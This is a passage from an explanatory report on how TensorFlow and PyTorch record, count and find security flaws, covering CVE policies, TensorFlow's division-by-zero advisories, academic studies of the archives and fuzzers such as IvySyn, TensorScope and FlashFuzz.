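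Debian's tracker lists the name error in Debian 12 as "vulnerable (no DSA)", which means that the project is not issuing a separate security advisory. CVE-2025-32434 has the same entry, although that flaw let a crafted file run code when someone loaded it with `weights_only`, the option PyTorch's developers recommend for files from strangers. Eight newer records near the top of the list also concern files that PyTorch loads, and several of their titles mention code injection or unsafe deserialization (deserialization turns a file back into objects in memory). Because the labels are identical, they don't help an administrator tell these flaws from an error in a compiler.

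Errors in vulnerability records can also cause false alarms. Debian's list describes CVE-2025-46153 as affecting PyTorch "before 3.7.0". This is almost certainly a mistake for 2.7.0, because PyTorch had only reached version 2.10 when a later record in the list appeared. A scanner that relied on the listed number would keep flagging every copy of PyTorch, including those with the fix.

### Both arguments against the three attackers

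Hardly anyone objects to adding a check for a stride of zero. Much of this disagreement is over whether to announce the missing check as a vulnerability with a CVE number, which depends on who could have supplied the zero. The table applies each policy to a few typical flaws, regardless of which framework they came from.

| Flaw | Who can cause it | TensorFlow, earlier | TensorFlow, current | PyTorch |
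|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling crashes on a stride of zero | program author, model supplier | yes | no | no |
| The compiler raises a name error | program author, model supplier | no | no | no |
| A specially built model corrupts memory | model supplier | yes | no | no |
| A PNG image crashes a harmless model | input sender | yes | probably | unclear |
| A huge tile fails with a clean error | program author, model supplier | no | no | no |

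The argument against counting these crashes as vulnerabilities is convincing when the program's author triggers them, because someone running a Python notebook can already end their own process. An operator who lets people call selected framework functions but blocks the rest of Python is responsible for deciding which functions are safe.

Both sides oversimplify the case of a malicious model supplier. In full TensorFlow, a SavedModel can already write files and abort the process, so a crashing kernel gives the supplier no new ability. TensorFlow's earlier policy mentions a possible defence, which is to allow only a short list of safe operations. If a service does that, a crash in a permitted operation does real harm, and memory corruption does much more, because it could restore every ability the list was meant to remove.

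TensorFlow Lite is similar. Its built-in operations mostly do arithmetic, and a `.tflite` file that uses only those has no obvious way to read a user's messages. Whoever supplies the file can already hang the app with an endless While loop, so another way to crash it matters little, but a flaw that lets the file run the supplier's own code is much more serious. The argument that models are programs is a reason to dismiss only the crashes, and a policy that also uses it to dismiss memory corruption goes too far.

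The case for announcing a flaw is strongest when someone who can only send input can trigger it, because that person has no other way to stop the process. TensorFlow's developers still publish some records of such flaws. According to stack.watch, CVE-2025-0649, published in May 2025, covers a crash in TensorFlow Serving, the project's server for models. Certain input in JSON, a text format that web services use for requests, could make a function call itself without limit until the server crashed. The flaw has a score of 7.5, the same as the "not implemented" error in PyTorch's compiler. Here the assumptions behind the score are plausible, since the server's purpose is to answer requests.

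Red Hat's severity ratings for AI flaws come closest to making this distinction a rule. Its analysts rate a flaw "moderate" if it lets someone cause a denial of service on a model through an inference endpoint, the address to which users send their data. By that criterion, the flaw that a zero-sized tensor triggers in Convolution3DTranspose would be moderate on a service that accepts tensors of any shape, but the zero would never reach the kernel on a service that first resizes every scan to fixed dimensions.

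## Evidence from the archive: what TensorFlow's advisories add up to

Under TensorFlow's earlier rule, every unclean exit counted as a vulnerability, so the project's archive holds many crashes that other projects might have fixed without an announcement. TensorFlow's advisory index has 433 entries, including an early one that never got a number. The table sorts them by the words in their titles.

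| Year | Advisories | Division by zero | CHECK failure | Out-of-bounds access | Null pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2019 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 34 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2021 | 200 | 46 | 17 | 53 | 34 |
| 2022 | 170 | 7 | 58 | 23 | 8 |
| 2023 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 433 | 58 | 76 | 93 | 50 |

Four titles name two kinds of flaw, so they appear in two columns. Another 160 fit no column. Some mention an integer overflow or a memory leak, and others are as vague as "Incomplete validation in SparseAdd".

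Out-of-bounds accesses, including buffer overflows, are the largest group. At least a fifth of the archive therefore concerns faults that might reveal or change data in memory, not just crash the program.

The true total is higher than 433. The index omits the crash in Convolution3DTranspose, which has a TensorFlow advisory on GitHub, and the `upper_bound` crash that the developers fixed in May 2023. It also has no entries from 2024 or later, although a few CVE records for TensorFlow have appeared since then.

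TensorFlow's developers published the advisories in batches around releases. Of the 200 advisories from 2021, 108 belong to version 2.5.0, 58 to version 2.6.0 and 34 to version 2.7.0. A monthly chart would show a few tall spikes, which reflect the release schedule more than when anyone made or found the mistakes.

### The 58 divisions by zero

Forty-two of the 58 titles mention a division by zero. The other 16 mention a floating-point exception, or FPE. Dividing the lowest possible integer by −1 also causes an FPE, so a few of the 16 could be overflows. Two entries from 2023 share the title "FPE in TensorListSplit with XLA" and may describe a single flaw. The count probably also misses some divisions by zero whose titles mention neither term, such as "Crash in max_pool3d when size argument is 0 or negative". So 58 is a good estimate, but another careful reader could reach a slightly different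 count.

| Kind of operation | TensorFlow | TensorFlow Lite | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 11 | 5 | Conv2D, Conv3D, DepthwiseConv |
| Pooling and padding | 4 | 3 | FractionalAvgPool, MaxPoolGradWithArgmax |
| Rearranging, splitting or looking up elements | 9 | 9 | Reverse, Split, SpaceToDepth, EmbeddingLookup |
| Arithmetic and normalisation | 9 | 2 | QuantizedAdd, SparseMatMul, FusedBatchNorm |
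| Other | 3 | 3 | AudioSpectrogram, SVDF |
| Total | 36 | 22 | |

Only three of the 58 titles name operations whose purpose is to divide: SparseDenseCwiseDiv, ResourceScatterDiv and TensorFlow Lite's division operations. In most of the others, the division is in code that supports the main calculation. A convolution, for instance, only multiplies and adds, but its kernel divides to work out sizes and share the work among processor threads.

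Conv2DBackpropFilter, which calculates how training should adjust a convolution's filter, crashed while dividing work among threads. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-29538* (2021), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, explains that the kernel computes the size of a unit of work from the shapes of the tensors. If all the tensors are empty, that size is zero, and the kernel divides by it. The three-dimensional version also crashed when there was no work to divide. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-29522*, it used an unchecked divisor to calculate the size of a "shard", one thread's portion of the work.

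Some operations use division to compute the result itself. UnravelIndex, for example, turns a position in a flattened tensor back into coordinates. In a grid with three rows and four columns, counting from zero, position 7 is in row 7 / 4 = 1 and column 7 % 4 = 3. If the caller describes a grid with no columns, the kernel divides by zero. GCVE's title for this flaw places it in TensorFlow Lite, but the linked source file belongs to the full version of TensorFlow, so anyone sorting CVE records by title would put it in the wrong group.

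A kernel could also crash on empty tensors even when it had a check for them. TensorFlow's in-place operations, which change a tensor without copying it, had a check meant to skip the calculation for empty tensors, but it combined two conditions with "or" instead of "and", so some empty tensors got through.

Of the 58 flaws, the developers fixed 32 in version 2.5.0, in May 2021, and 15 of those were in TensorFlow Lite. After that the numbers fell quickly:

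| Version | 2.5.0 | 2.6.0 | 2.7.0 | 2.8.0 | 2.9.0 | 2.10.0 | 2.11.0 | 2.12.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions by zero fixed | 32 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The decline in division-by-zero advisories could mean that the developers had removed most of the easy cases, or that people had stopped looking for them. The number of titles that mention CHECK rose from 17 in 2021 to 58 in 2022, and the developers are unlikely to have suddenly begun adding many more bad assertions. New bug finders with different methods would explain the increase better, and could also explain part of the fall in divisions by zero.

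GCVE counts 626 CVE records across all software with the label CWE-369, for division by zero. If each of the 58 advisories has one such record, TensorFlow accounts for about 9% of them. That is a large share for one project, but it depends on who requests a CVE number for a division by zero and who chooses the label. PyTorch's crash on a stride of zero, CVE-2025-2953, has the label for improper release of a resource, so it would be missing from the 626.

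### One operation, five advisories

Conv2D, the ordinary two-dimensional convolution, is among the most widely used operations in image models. Between May 2021 and September 2022, TensorFlow's developers published five advisories about divisions by zero in Conv2D or in code that convolutions share:

| Advisory | Fixed in | What was zero | Where the division happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFSA-2021-015 | 2.5.0 | the filter's number of channels | the kernel |
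| TFSA-2021-150 | 2.6.0 | all dimensions of image and filter | the shape function |
| TFSA-2021-187 | 2.7.0 | at least one dimension of the filter | the kernel |
| TFSA-2022-001 | 2.8.0 | the stride | the cost estimator |
| TFSA-2022-124 | 2.10.0 | the height of the image | not stated |

In the first case, a validity check caused the crash. The number of channels in the image has to be a multiple of the number in the filter, so the kernel calculated `in_depth % patch_depth` and compared the remainder with zero. GitHub's *Division by 0 in `Conv2D`* (2021) shows a call with an image and a filter that both have the shape [0, 0, 0, 0], which makes the kernel compute 0 % 0 and ends the process.

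Three months later, the same call crashed TensorFlow again. The program in OSV's *Division by 0 in most convolution operators* (2021) differs from the first mainly by one extra line, which turns off TensorFlow 2 behaviour. TensorFlow then builds a graph before running anything, and in doing so it runs shape functions that eager mode skips. The shape function for convolutions performed several divisions without checking the divisors. A fix in the kernel could not prevent this crash, because the process ended before the kernel started. A search for similar divisions after the first report might have found the mistake.

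The third advisory looks more like the result of an incomplete repair. GitHub's *FPE in convolutions with zero size filters* (2021) points to `conv_ops.cc`, the same file as the first, and describes a division by zero when the filter is empty. A filter's four dimensions are height, width, and the numbers of input and output channels. The first report concerned only the input channels. If the developers responded by checking only that number, a filter with a height of zero would still have passed. The advisory gives no program or line number, so this is an inference.

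TFSA-2022-001 is titled "Floating point division by 0 when executing convolution operators", but according to NVD's *CVE-2022-21725*, the fault is in a function that estimates how much computation a convolution will need. That function did not check that the stride was positive. Both the code and the divisor differ from those in the earlier cases, so no improvement to the first repair would have prevented this crash.

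The last case is the subtlest. In GitHub's *TensorFlow vulnerable to floating point exception in `Conv2D`* (2022), the filter and the stride are valid, and only the image is empty. It has a height of 0 and a width of 2. The call also asks for padding, which adds a border of zeros one pixel wide on every side. With a 1 × 1 filter and a stride of 1, the size of the output is:

height = (0 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 1 + 1 = 2

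width = (2 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 1 + 1 = 4

An image with no pixels therefore produces an output of eight zeros. A shortcut that returns an empty output for an empty input would not apply here, though a programmer might reasonably expect it to. The advisory attributes the division by zero to this combination, on both CPUs and GPUs, but doesn't identify the line. It is the only one of the five in which everything a model's author would normally choose is valid.

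So one of the four later advisories probably stemmed from an incomplete repair, two concerned separate code paths, and the last involved a combination that earlier checks apparently did not cover. Other operations also have more than one advisory. TensorFlow Lite's depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately, has division-by-zero advisories from 2021 and 2022. MITRE's *Division by zero in TFLite* describes the second, in which an attacker supplies a crafted model. UnravelIndex and TensorFlow Lite's pooling code also appear twice each.

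The number 58 counts reports of missing checks, and repeated reports like these can come from one mistaken assumption, that a dimension is never zero. A user who installed version 2.5.0 to fix the Conv2D crash still had four related crashes, whether or not they shared a cause.

### Two studies of the archives

Researchers have also counted flaws across several projects. The most detailed counts draw on more than advisories, because a developer can fix a serious flaw without announcing it.

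In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues used a program to search the commit messages of seven libraries, up to 1 September 2021, for security-related words. They found 5,609 candidates, read the messages, the code and any linked discussions, and kept 683 commits as vulnerability fixes. Of these, 250 were from TensorFlow, 149 were from NumPy, and the rest were from PyTorch, pandas, scikit-learn, mlpack and SciPy.

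| Type | Vulnerabilities | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 226 | leaks, null pointers, infinite loops |
| Numeric | 198 | integer overflow, lost precision, division by zero |
| Buffer | 96 | out-of-bounds access, stack overflow |
| Resource | 54 | use of uninitialised data |
| Concurrency | 47 | threads that interfere with or block each other |
| Other | 62 | |

The most common group of causes, at 31%, involved data types and tensor properties. In TensorFlow, the most common of these was failing to validate a tensor's properties, such as its shape. Another 30% of causes were mostly faulty memory management and invalid memory access. The symptoms were resource exhaustion in 208 vulnerabilities, segmentation faults in 178 and other crashes in 139. These make up 77% of the total, so most of the vulnerabilities again led to a loss of availability. The rest mostly produced unexpected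 results. The most common fix, at 23%, was to add a check.

The researchers defined vulnerabilities broadly. One cause they list, with nine examples in pandas, is a date too far in the past or future for a timestamp that counts nanoseconds. They also counted a scikit-learn function that returned infinity after a multiplication went out of range. These are real bugs, but it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from either. NumPy accounted for 64 of the 133 memory leaks, so resource consumption is prominent partly because one library manages a lot of memory manually.

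Even the ranking of vulnerability types depended on which libraries the researchers included. An earlier version of the paper, by Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2022), covered 596 vulnerabilities in five libraries, and numeric flaws were the most common by a small margin. The final version added mlpack and SciPy, which had many memory leaks, and memory flaws became the most common.

The earlier version also reports an experiment that may help explain the repeated convolution flaws. The researchers built a tool called DeepMut, which inserts small faults modelled on past vulnerabilities into working code and checks whether the project's tests detect them. The tests missed more than 1,000 of these faults in TensorFlow's kernels. Tests that miss a fault when it is introduced will not help a developer find an old one either.

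The study is a poor guide to divisions by zero. It found 17 across all seven libraries, only two of them in TensorFlow, when TensorFlow's own index already listed 43. It also counts 36 CVE records for TensorFlow, although the index had about 200 entries by then. The paper does not explain these differences. Developers may have described many fixes as added validation, so the search missed them or the researchers classified them as something else. The earlier version of the paper states that PyTorch, scikit-learn, pandas and NumPy had no CVE records, but NumPy's CVE-2017-12852, the endless loop that hung a sound classifier, was already four years old.

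A larger study, *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), came to a very different result. It covered TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Caffe and the image library OpenCV up to 10 January 2023, combining 443 CVE records from NVD with GitHub changes whose descriptions contained words such as "crash", "overflow" or "validate". Two of the researchers labelled the results independently and agreed on nearly all of them. The final dataset has 3,049 vulnerabilities, 2,154 (71%) of them in TensorFlow.

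Lai and colleagues sorted the causes into seven groups. The largest group with a reported figure is poor control of resources such as tensors, memory and pointers, with 950 cases. Incorrect calculations account for 418. In a separate analysis of vulnerabilities specific to deep learning, they attributed 69% to unchecked tensor properties and 28% to unchecked algorithm parameters. Division by zero made up 19% of this subset, and reachable assertions, the category for CHECK failures, made up 10%.

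The share of divisions by zero therefore varies enormously with the method:

| What was counted | Total | Divisions by zero | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow's advisory index, by title | 433 | 58 | 13% |
| Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, seven libraries | 683 | 17 | 2.5% |
| Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, TensorFlow only | 250 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Lai and colleagues, deep-learning flaws only | not given | not given | 19% |

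The categories do not match exactly either. Lai and colleagues, for example, discuss a repair to batch normalisation in Keras, a step that rescales data by dividing it by its standard deviation. The divisor is a floating-point number, so a zero might produce a useless model but would not normally crash the process.

Their method may also favour TensorFlow-style flaws. The researchers tested their search words on TensorFlow's advisories and adjusted them to find as many as possible. The finished search had a precision of 99% on those advisories, compared with an accuracy of 82% on changes from GitHub. These words should work best for a project that describes its flaws as TensorFlow's developers do. If a PyTorch developer fixed the same kind of mistake and described the change as "handle empty batch", the description would contain none of the search words.

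The paper's introduction reports "exponential growth", from 34 TensorFlow vulnerabilities in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by January 2023. This seems to compare one year's count with running totals. The index lists 34 advisories for 2020 alone, while 243 matches the total for all years through 2021 (7 + 2 + 34 + 200). Adding the 170 from 2022 gives 413, close to the paper's 407. The yearly count rose from 34 in 2020 to 200 in 2021, then fell to 170 in 2022.

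### Why the counts say little about code quality

Comparing TensorFlow and PyTorch shows how much vulnerability counts depend on what people choose to report. Lai and colleagues provide the figures for code size, CVE records and the larger vulnerability count, and Shiri Harzevili and colleagues provide the smaller count.

| Measure | TensorFlow | PyTorch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of C and C++ | 2.26 million | 1.21 million | 1.9 |
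| Vulnerabilities, smaller study (2021) | 250 | 75 | 3.3 |
| Vulnerabilities, larger study (2023) | 2,154 | 217 | 9.9 |
| CVE records | 407 | 1 | 407 |

The gap in CVE records between TensorFlow and PyTorch mainly reflects the two projects' different policies. Of the five projects in the larger study, only TensorFlow maintained an official list of advisories. TensorFlow may well have had more flaws than PyTorch, since it had nearly twice as much compiled code, but code quality can't explain why the ratio between the two projects is 3 by one measure and 407 by another.

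The way developers divide flaws into advisories also changes the total. In version 2.5.0, they fixed 15 divisions by zero in TensorFlow Lite and published 15 advisories, one for each operation or piece of shared code. Three months later, they published a single advisory for "most convolution operators". If they had also grouped the 15 TensorFlow Lite flaws into one advisory, the total for 2021 would be 186 instead of 200 for the same code and repairs.

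The number of recorded flaws also depends on how closely people look for them. Two companies' security teams reported all 32 of the divisions by zero fixed in version 2.5.0. If those teams had spent the spring of 2021 on a different framework, TensorFlow's record would list far fewer flaws, but its users would have been worse off because the crashes would still have been there.

Databases also distort the record. The last Conv2D flaw is one of the 2022 flaws that reappeared under new numbers in July 2026. OSV lists it as *TensorFlow vulnerable to floating point exception in `Conv2D`* (2026). TensorFlow's index lists the same flaw as affecting versions up to and including 2.10.0, but the GitHub advisory lists 2.10.0 as the version with the fix.

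The drop to 20 advisories in 2023 and none afterwards is the clearest reason not to treat the archive as a measure of quality. It coincides with a change in what TensorFlow's developers accept as a vulnerability, and people continued to report floating-point exceptions in 2024. The archive is good evidence that particular kernels lacked certain checks, because the developers confirmed and repaired each flaw. Finding out which of two frameworks has more such gaps would require testing both with the same tool and effort, and counting all crashes, including those without a CVE number.

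## Evidence from experiments: what automated testing of frameworks finds

A fuzzer can test two frameworks with the same effort and count every crash it triggers, including those that never get a CVE record. Researchers have built many fuzzers for TensorFlow and PyTorch since 2021. The hard part is producing inputs that pass a framework's checks but that the code behind those checks cannot handle.

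### Why random bytes rarely reach a kernel

The simplest fuzzers feed random bytes to a program. This can work for a program that reads files, but a kernel needs tensors whose types and shapes fit together. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) lists six rules for TensorFlow's Conv2D. The image and the filter must each have four dimensions, and the image must have one of six data types. The filter's shape must fit the number of channels in the image. The list of strides must have four entries, and the first and last must be 1.

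Suppose a fuzzer gives each tensor between zero and four dimensions and picks one of 20 data types. It picks the filter's channel count and the two outer strides from the numbers 0 to 15. If it gets everything else right, the chance of satisfying all the rules is:

1/5 × 1/5 × 6/20 × 1/16 × 1/16 × 1/16 ≈ 0.000003

About three calls in a million would get through, and TensorFlow would reject the rest with an ordinary error.

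A fuzzer that only produces sensible inputs would not find many bugs either. The Conv2D crashes came from inputs that passed the code's checks but broke a rule it did not check, such as inputs with a filter height of zero. A fuzzer should therefore produce inputs that are normal except in one or two respects.

### AIModel-Mutator: changing a saved model

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2021) presented one of the early tools, *AIModel-Mutator*, at the security conference Black Hat Europe. Most of them worked at the Chinese company Baidu, and two, Ying Wang and Yakun Zhang, had reported the division by zero in FractionalAvgPool. They were considering a malicious supplier who publishes a model that fails even on normal inputs.

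Random changes to a model file usually fail because TensorFlow rejects the file's format. AIModel-Mutator instead loads the file, reconstructs the graph of operations and changes it. It can replace an operation with another from TensorFlow's list of registered operations, which also specifies the data types each one accepts. It then chooses new shapes and values for the tensors. Other parts of the graph may have to change to match. For example, a placeholder, through which data enters the model, needs a type and shape compatible with the new tensor.

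The tool favours tensors with 0, 1, 2 or 4 dimensions, because many operations reject tensors with more, and it often sets the size of a dimension to zero. The resulting empty tensors are more likely than normal ones to crash a kernel. They are also easier to build, because TensorFlow's function for creating a constant normally requires values that fit the shape but accepts any values if the shape contains a zero.

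Some rules connect several tensors. A sparse tensor, for instance, stores only the positions and values of its nonzero elements, and each position needs one coordinate per dimension. A tool that changed the positions and the shape independently would rarely satisfy this rule.

Feng and colleagues tested TensorFlow 2.4.3 and found six new vulnerabilities, which TensorFlow's developers confirmed. They gave no running time, CVE numbers or comparison with other tools. They also built models for 66 flaws that already had CVE numbers, which shows that an attacker can cause these crashes with just a model file, without writing the program that loads it.

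### IvySyn: from the kernel to a Python program

Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *IvySyn*, described a tool from Brown University and Columbia University that first crashes a kernel and then works out which Python call would do the same. It has six steps:

1. A script finds the kernels in the framework's source code. In TensorFlow, these are classes that inherit from a common template, `OpKernel`, and define their own `Compute` method. In PyTorch, a single file lists the kernels and the types of their arguments.
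2. The script renames each kernel and puts a wrapper in its place.
3. IvySyn runs the tests that the framework's developers wrote for their own use. When one of them calls a kernel, it reaches the wrapper, which calls the real kernel many times with different arguments. The rest of the framework is then in a normal state, as it would be in a real program.
4. The wrapper takes the arguments from prepared pools. These contain zeros, empty lists, very large and very small numbers, and tensors with random dimensions (including zero) or as many as 15 dimensions.
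5. Before each call, the wrapper writes the number of the combination to a log. If the call crashes the process, the log shows which arguments were responsible. A separate process then restarts the test.
6. IvySyn looks up which Python function leads to the kernel and writes a short program that calls it with those arguments.

The third step solves most of the problem of invalid inputs, because the developers' tests already contain valid arguments. Declared C++ types also help, because IvySyn can use them to determine whether an argument should be a number, a list or a tensor.

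One of the crashes was in EditDistance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The kernel calculated where to write the result and checked whether this position was past the end of the output, but not whether it was negative. IvySyn supplied a large negative number, and the kernel wrote to memory outside the tensor. The developers fixed the bug by adding `0 <= loc` to the existing condition.

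Christou and colleagues tested TensorFlow 2.6 and PyTorch 1.11, with a limit of 20 minutes per kernel. A full run took about 12 hours for TensorFlow and 45 hours for PyTorch. Of the 1,159 kernels tested, 184 crashed, and IvySyn produced working Python programs for 135 of them. The frameworks' developers confirmed and fixed 61 vulnerabilities, 39 of which received CVE numbers.

The researchers compared IvySyn with Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python, which favours inputs that reach new code. On 308 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn found a median of 71 crashes in about nine hours. Atheris found 35. When the researchers also gave it the argument types, it found 59 but took about 85 hours. IvySyn does not measure which code it reaches. Reaching new code is a poor guide to finding a division by zero, because the same line runs whether the divisor is 8 or 0.

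Google was already testing TensorFlow with the fuzzer Atheris. In *IvySyn*, a post on the blog of Brown's computer science department, Christou called the number of flaws the IvySyn tool had found surprisingly large for frameworks that several groups were testing. But IvySyn's designers had studied about 240 TensorFlow CVE records before choosing its pools of test values, so the tool was especially good at finding repeats of known mistakes.

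IvySyn changes only the inputs to `Compute`, so it misses crashes that depend on an attribute, such as those caused by a stride of zero in a TensorFlow convolution. DocTer, a fuzzer that takes its rules from documentation, can change attributes. In a comparison on 125 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn produced a median of 15 crashing programs and DocTer 12, but each found crashes that the other missed.

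### Learning the rules for arguments

A fuzzer can also learn what inputs an operation accepts. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes two early methods. FreeFuzz ran code from public projects, recorded the arguments and changed them slightly, for example by replacing 32-bit numbers with 16-bit ones. DocTer extracted rules from documentation, after people had labelled 30% of the parameters by hand.

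Documentation leaves out many rules. TensorFlow's BatchMatMulV3, for example, multiplies matrices, so the last dimension of the first tensor must match the second-to-last dimension of the other. According to Deng, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs*, the documentation does not mention this. Their tool, TensorScope, therefore also reads the source code. (*ConFL* (2023) describes another fuzzer that takes rules from kernel code.)

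TensorScope pairs operations that do the same job in different frameworks, such as TensorFlow's TruncateDiv and PyTorch's `torch.div`. It finds these pairs in converters, programs that translate models from one framework to another. It then collects rules from the lists of permitted types and from checks in the code, including `OP_REQUIRES` in TensorFlow and `TORCH_CHECK` in PyTorch. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, produces the test inputs. Some satisfy both frameworks' rules and should get deep into the code. Others satisfy only one framework's rules and are likely to expose differences between the two.

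If a framework rejects an input, TensorScope uses the error message to repair it. For example, if the error is that an argument should be a "double" tensor but is an "int32" tensor, the tool changes the type and tries again. When the tests stop reaching new code, TensorScope tries a wider range of values and adds zero, negative, extreme and empty values.

The fuzzer learns rules from developers' checks, which helps it generate inputs that pass them. Where a developer forgot a check, the fuzzer has no rule to learn, so it can still try the bad value.

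An experiment with 880 TensorFlow and PyTorch operations shows how much the unusual values mattered. Each version of TensorScope ran for six hours:

| Version | Lines of code reached | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 87,170 | 20 |
| With repairs from error messages | 110,428 | 25 |
| With wider ranges and unusual values | 91,896 | 38 |
| With both | 115,589 | 43 |

Repairing inputs let the tool reach 27% more code but exposed only five more bugs. Using wider ranges and unusual values exposed 18 more bugs, though it increased the code reached by just 5%.

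In 72 hours of testing on six frameworks, including TensorFlow 2.11 and PyTorch 1.12.1, TensorScope found 257 bugs, 230 of them new. Developers confirmed all of them, and 177 were crashes. Missing checks caused 158 of the bugs, including 31 caused by missing checks for empty values. The researchers received eight CVE numbers. Five were for TensorFlow, and the other three were for code-injection flaws, which are far more serious than crashes, in PyTorch and Baidu's framework Paddle.

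Deng, Meng and colleagues also ran four tools for five hours each on 800 operations. Atheris found 11 bugs, FreeFuzz 32 and DocTer 33. TensorScope found the most, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the paper's table gives 45 bugs while the figures in its text add up to 64.

TitanFuzz, by Deng, Xia and colleagues, instead relied on a language model to write code that followed the framework's rules. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, generated 25 short Python programs for each function in the framework. A smaller model, InCoder, then rewrote parts of them. The tool ran each program on a CPU and a GPU and looked for crashes and differing results.

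Because TitanFuzz wrote whole programs, it could find bugs that a single call would not trigger. One program read a table of data and grouped its rows in a loop until a size overflowed and a CHECK failed. TitanFuzz found 65 bugs in PyTorch 1.12 and TensorFlow 2.10. Developers confirmed 53, including 19 crashes, and 41 of the 53 were new. Earlier fuzzers that tested one function at a time could find only nine of the 53. TitanFuzz took about 31 hours to cover both frameworks at one minute per function, but the search for bugs used four minutes per function.

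### Fuzzers of 2025 and 2026

TitanFuzz was slow because it needed a language model for every new test. FlashFuzz, the tool by Qin and colleagues, usually uses the model only once per function. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the function's documentation and writes a harness, a small C++ program that turns random bytes into suitable arguments. An established fuzzer, libFuzzer, then supplies the bytes and keeps those that reach new code. In the same time, FlashFuzz generated nearly 1,200 times as many PyTorch inputs as TitanFuzz.

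In one harness, the first byte selects one of 12 data types. The harness divides the byte by 12 and uses the remainder, so a byte of 19 gives 7, which stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The next byte sets the number of dimensions in the same way, and later bytes set their lengths and fill the tensor. Almost any string of bytes therefore produces a usable tensor. For Conv2D, the harness always creates four dimensions, sets the outer strides to 1 and copies the channel count from the image to the filter.

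Qin and colleagues compared FlashFuzz with three other tools on PyTorch 2.2.0 and TensorFlow 2.16.1, allowing ten minutes per function. The table shows the share of inputs that passed the frameworks' checks. It gives a range for FlashFuzz because each comparison used a different set of functions.

| Tool | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| ACETest | 53% | 39% |
| Pathfinder | 62% | 18% |
| TitanFuzz, with a newer model | 61% | 54% |
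| FlashFuzz | 63–66% | 92–95% |

These percentages depend on the functions tested. *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) gives an average of only about 29% for ACETest, which extracts its rules from source code.

A higher share of valid inputs does not guarantee more crashes. When Qin and colleagues removed the ready-made helper functions from the instructions to Claude, the share of valid inputs for a sample of PyTorch functions rose from 65% to 77%, but the number of crashes fell from two to none. The resulting harnesses were simpler and reached less than half as much code.

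In the main search, FlashFuzz ran for eight hours per function on PyTorch 2.7.0 and TensorFlow 2.19.0 and found 42 new bugs. By the time of the paper, developers had confirmed 41 of them and fixed eight. Seven of the bugs were floating-point exceptions, five in PyTorch and two in TensorFlow, so these crashes still occurred in 2025. One was in PyTorch's `fmod`, which computes remainders and crashed on a particular large negative number. This suggests an integer overflow rather than a division by zero.

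A bug in PyTorch's `combinations` function also used up memory. The function lists the ways to choose items from a tensor, and Qin and colleagues asked it for every choice of ten items from eleven, with repeats allowed. There are 184,756 such choices when order is ignored, but the function first built all 11¹⁰ ordered versions, about 26 billion, and then removed the duplicates. The request was valid and its answer was small, so the memory use was a flaw in the code. Other users later reported similar problems with the function.

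Newer tools produce even fewer invalid inputs. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) describes Centaur, in which a language model writes rules for valid inputs and a solver generates inputs that satisfy them. More than 98% of its inputs were valid in both frameworks. Centaur found 26 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 18 of them and fixed one.

Researchers are also looking for bugs that do not cause a crash. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, most of them silent memory errors, in which the program accesses the wrong memory and keeps running. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model and known bugs to search for other silent ones. A zero can also cause a silent bug. In CVE-2025-46148, one of the PyTorch flaws that Yang and colleagues found,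 the compiler assumed that a value was positive when it could be zero, which led to a wrong answer.

### TensorFlow and PyTorch under the same tests

TensorFlow had 407 CVE records and PyTorch had one when Lai and colleagues counted them in January 2023. Fuzzers found much smaller differences:

| Tool | Versions (TensorFlow / PyTorch) | What the researchers counted | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
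| IvySyn | 2.6 / 1.11 | kernels that crashed | 103 | 81 |
| TitanFuzz | 2.10 / 1.12 | confirmed bugs | 22 | 31 |
| TensorScope | 2.11 / 1.10.0 and 1.12.1 | crashes | 26 | 28 |
| FlashFuzz | 2.19.0 / 2.7.0 | new bugs | 22 | 20 |

The table's rows are not comparable with one another, and the tools did not test equal numbers of functions in the two frameworks. IvySyn, for example, crashed 25% of the 412 TensorFlow kernels it tested and 11% of the 747 PyTorch kernels. Even so, no ratio in the table is close to 407 to 1.

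IvySyn's results also show where the difference in crash rates came from. These are the signals that ended the process in the 135 Python programs:

| Signal | Usual cause | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGABRT | failed CHECK | 56 | 0 |
| SIGSEGV | invalid memory access | 26 | 33 |
| SIGFPE | integer division by zero | 4 | 16 |

Excluding aborts, IvySyn crashed about 7% of the kernels in both TensorFlow and PyTorch. TensorFlow's overall crash rate was higher because it ends the process when an assertion fails. But among the invalid memory accesses, Christou and colleagues found 19 in PyTorch that might let an attacker read or change data, compared with eight in TensorFlow.

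PyTorch also had more floating-point exceptions than TensorFlow, 16 compared with 4, and IvySyn triggered 12 of the 16 with a plain zero. TensorFlow probably had fewer because its developers had fixed 43 of its 58 recorded divisions by zero by version 2.6.0.

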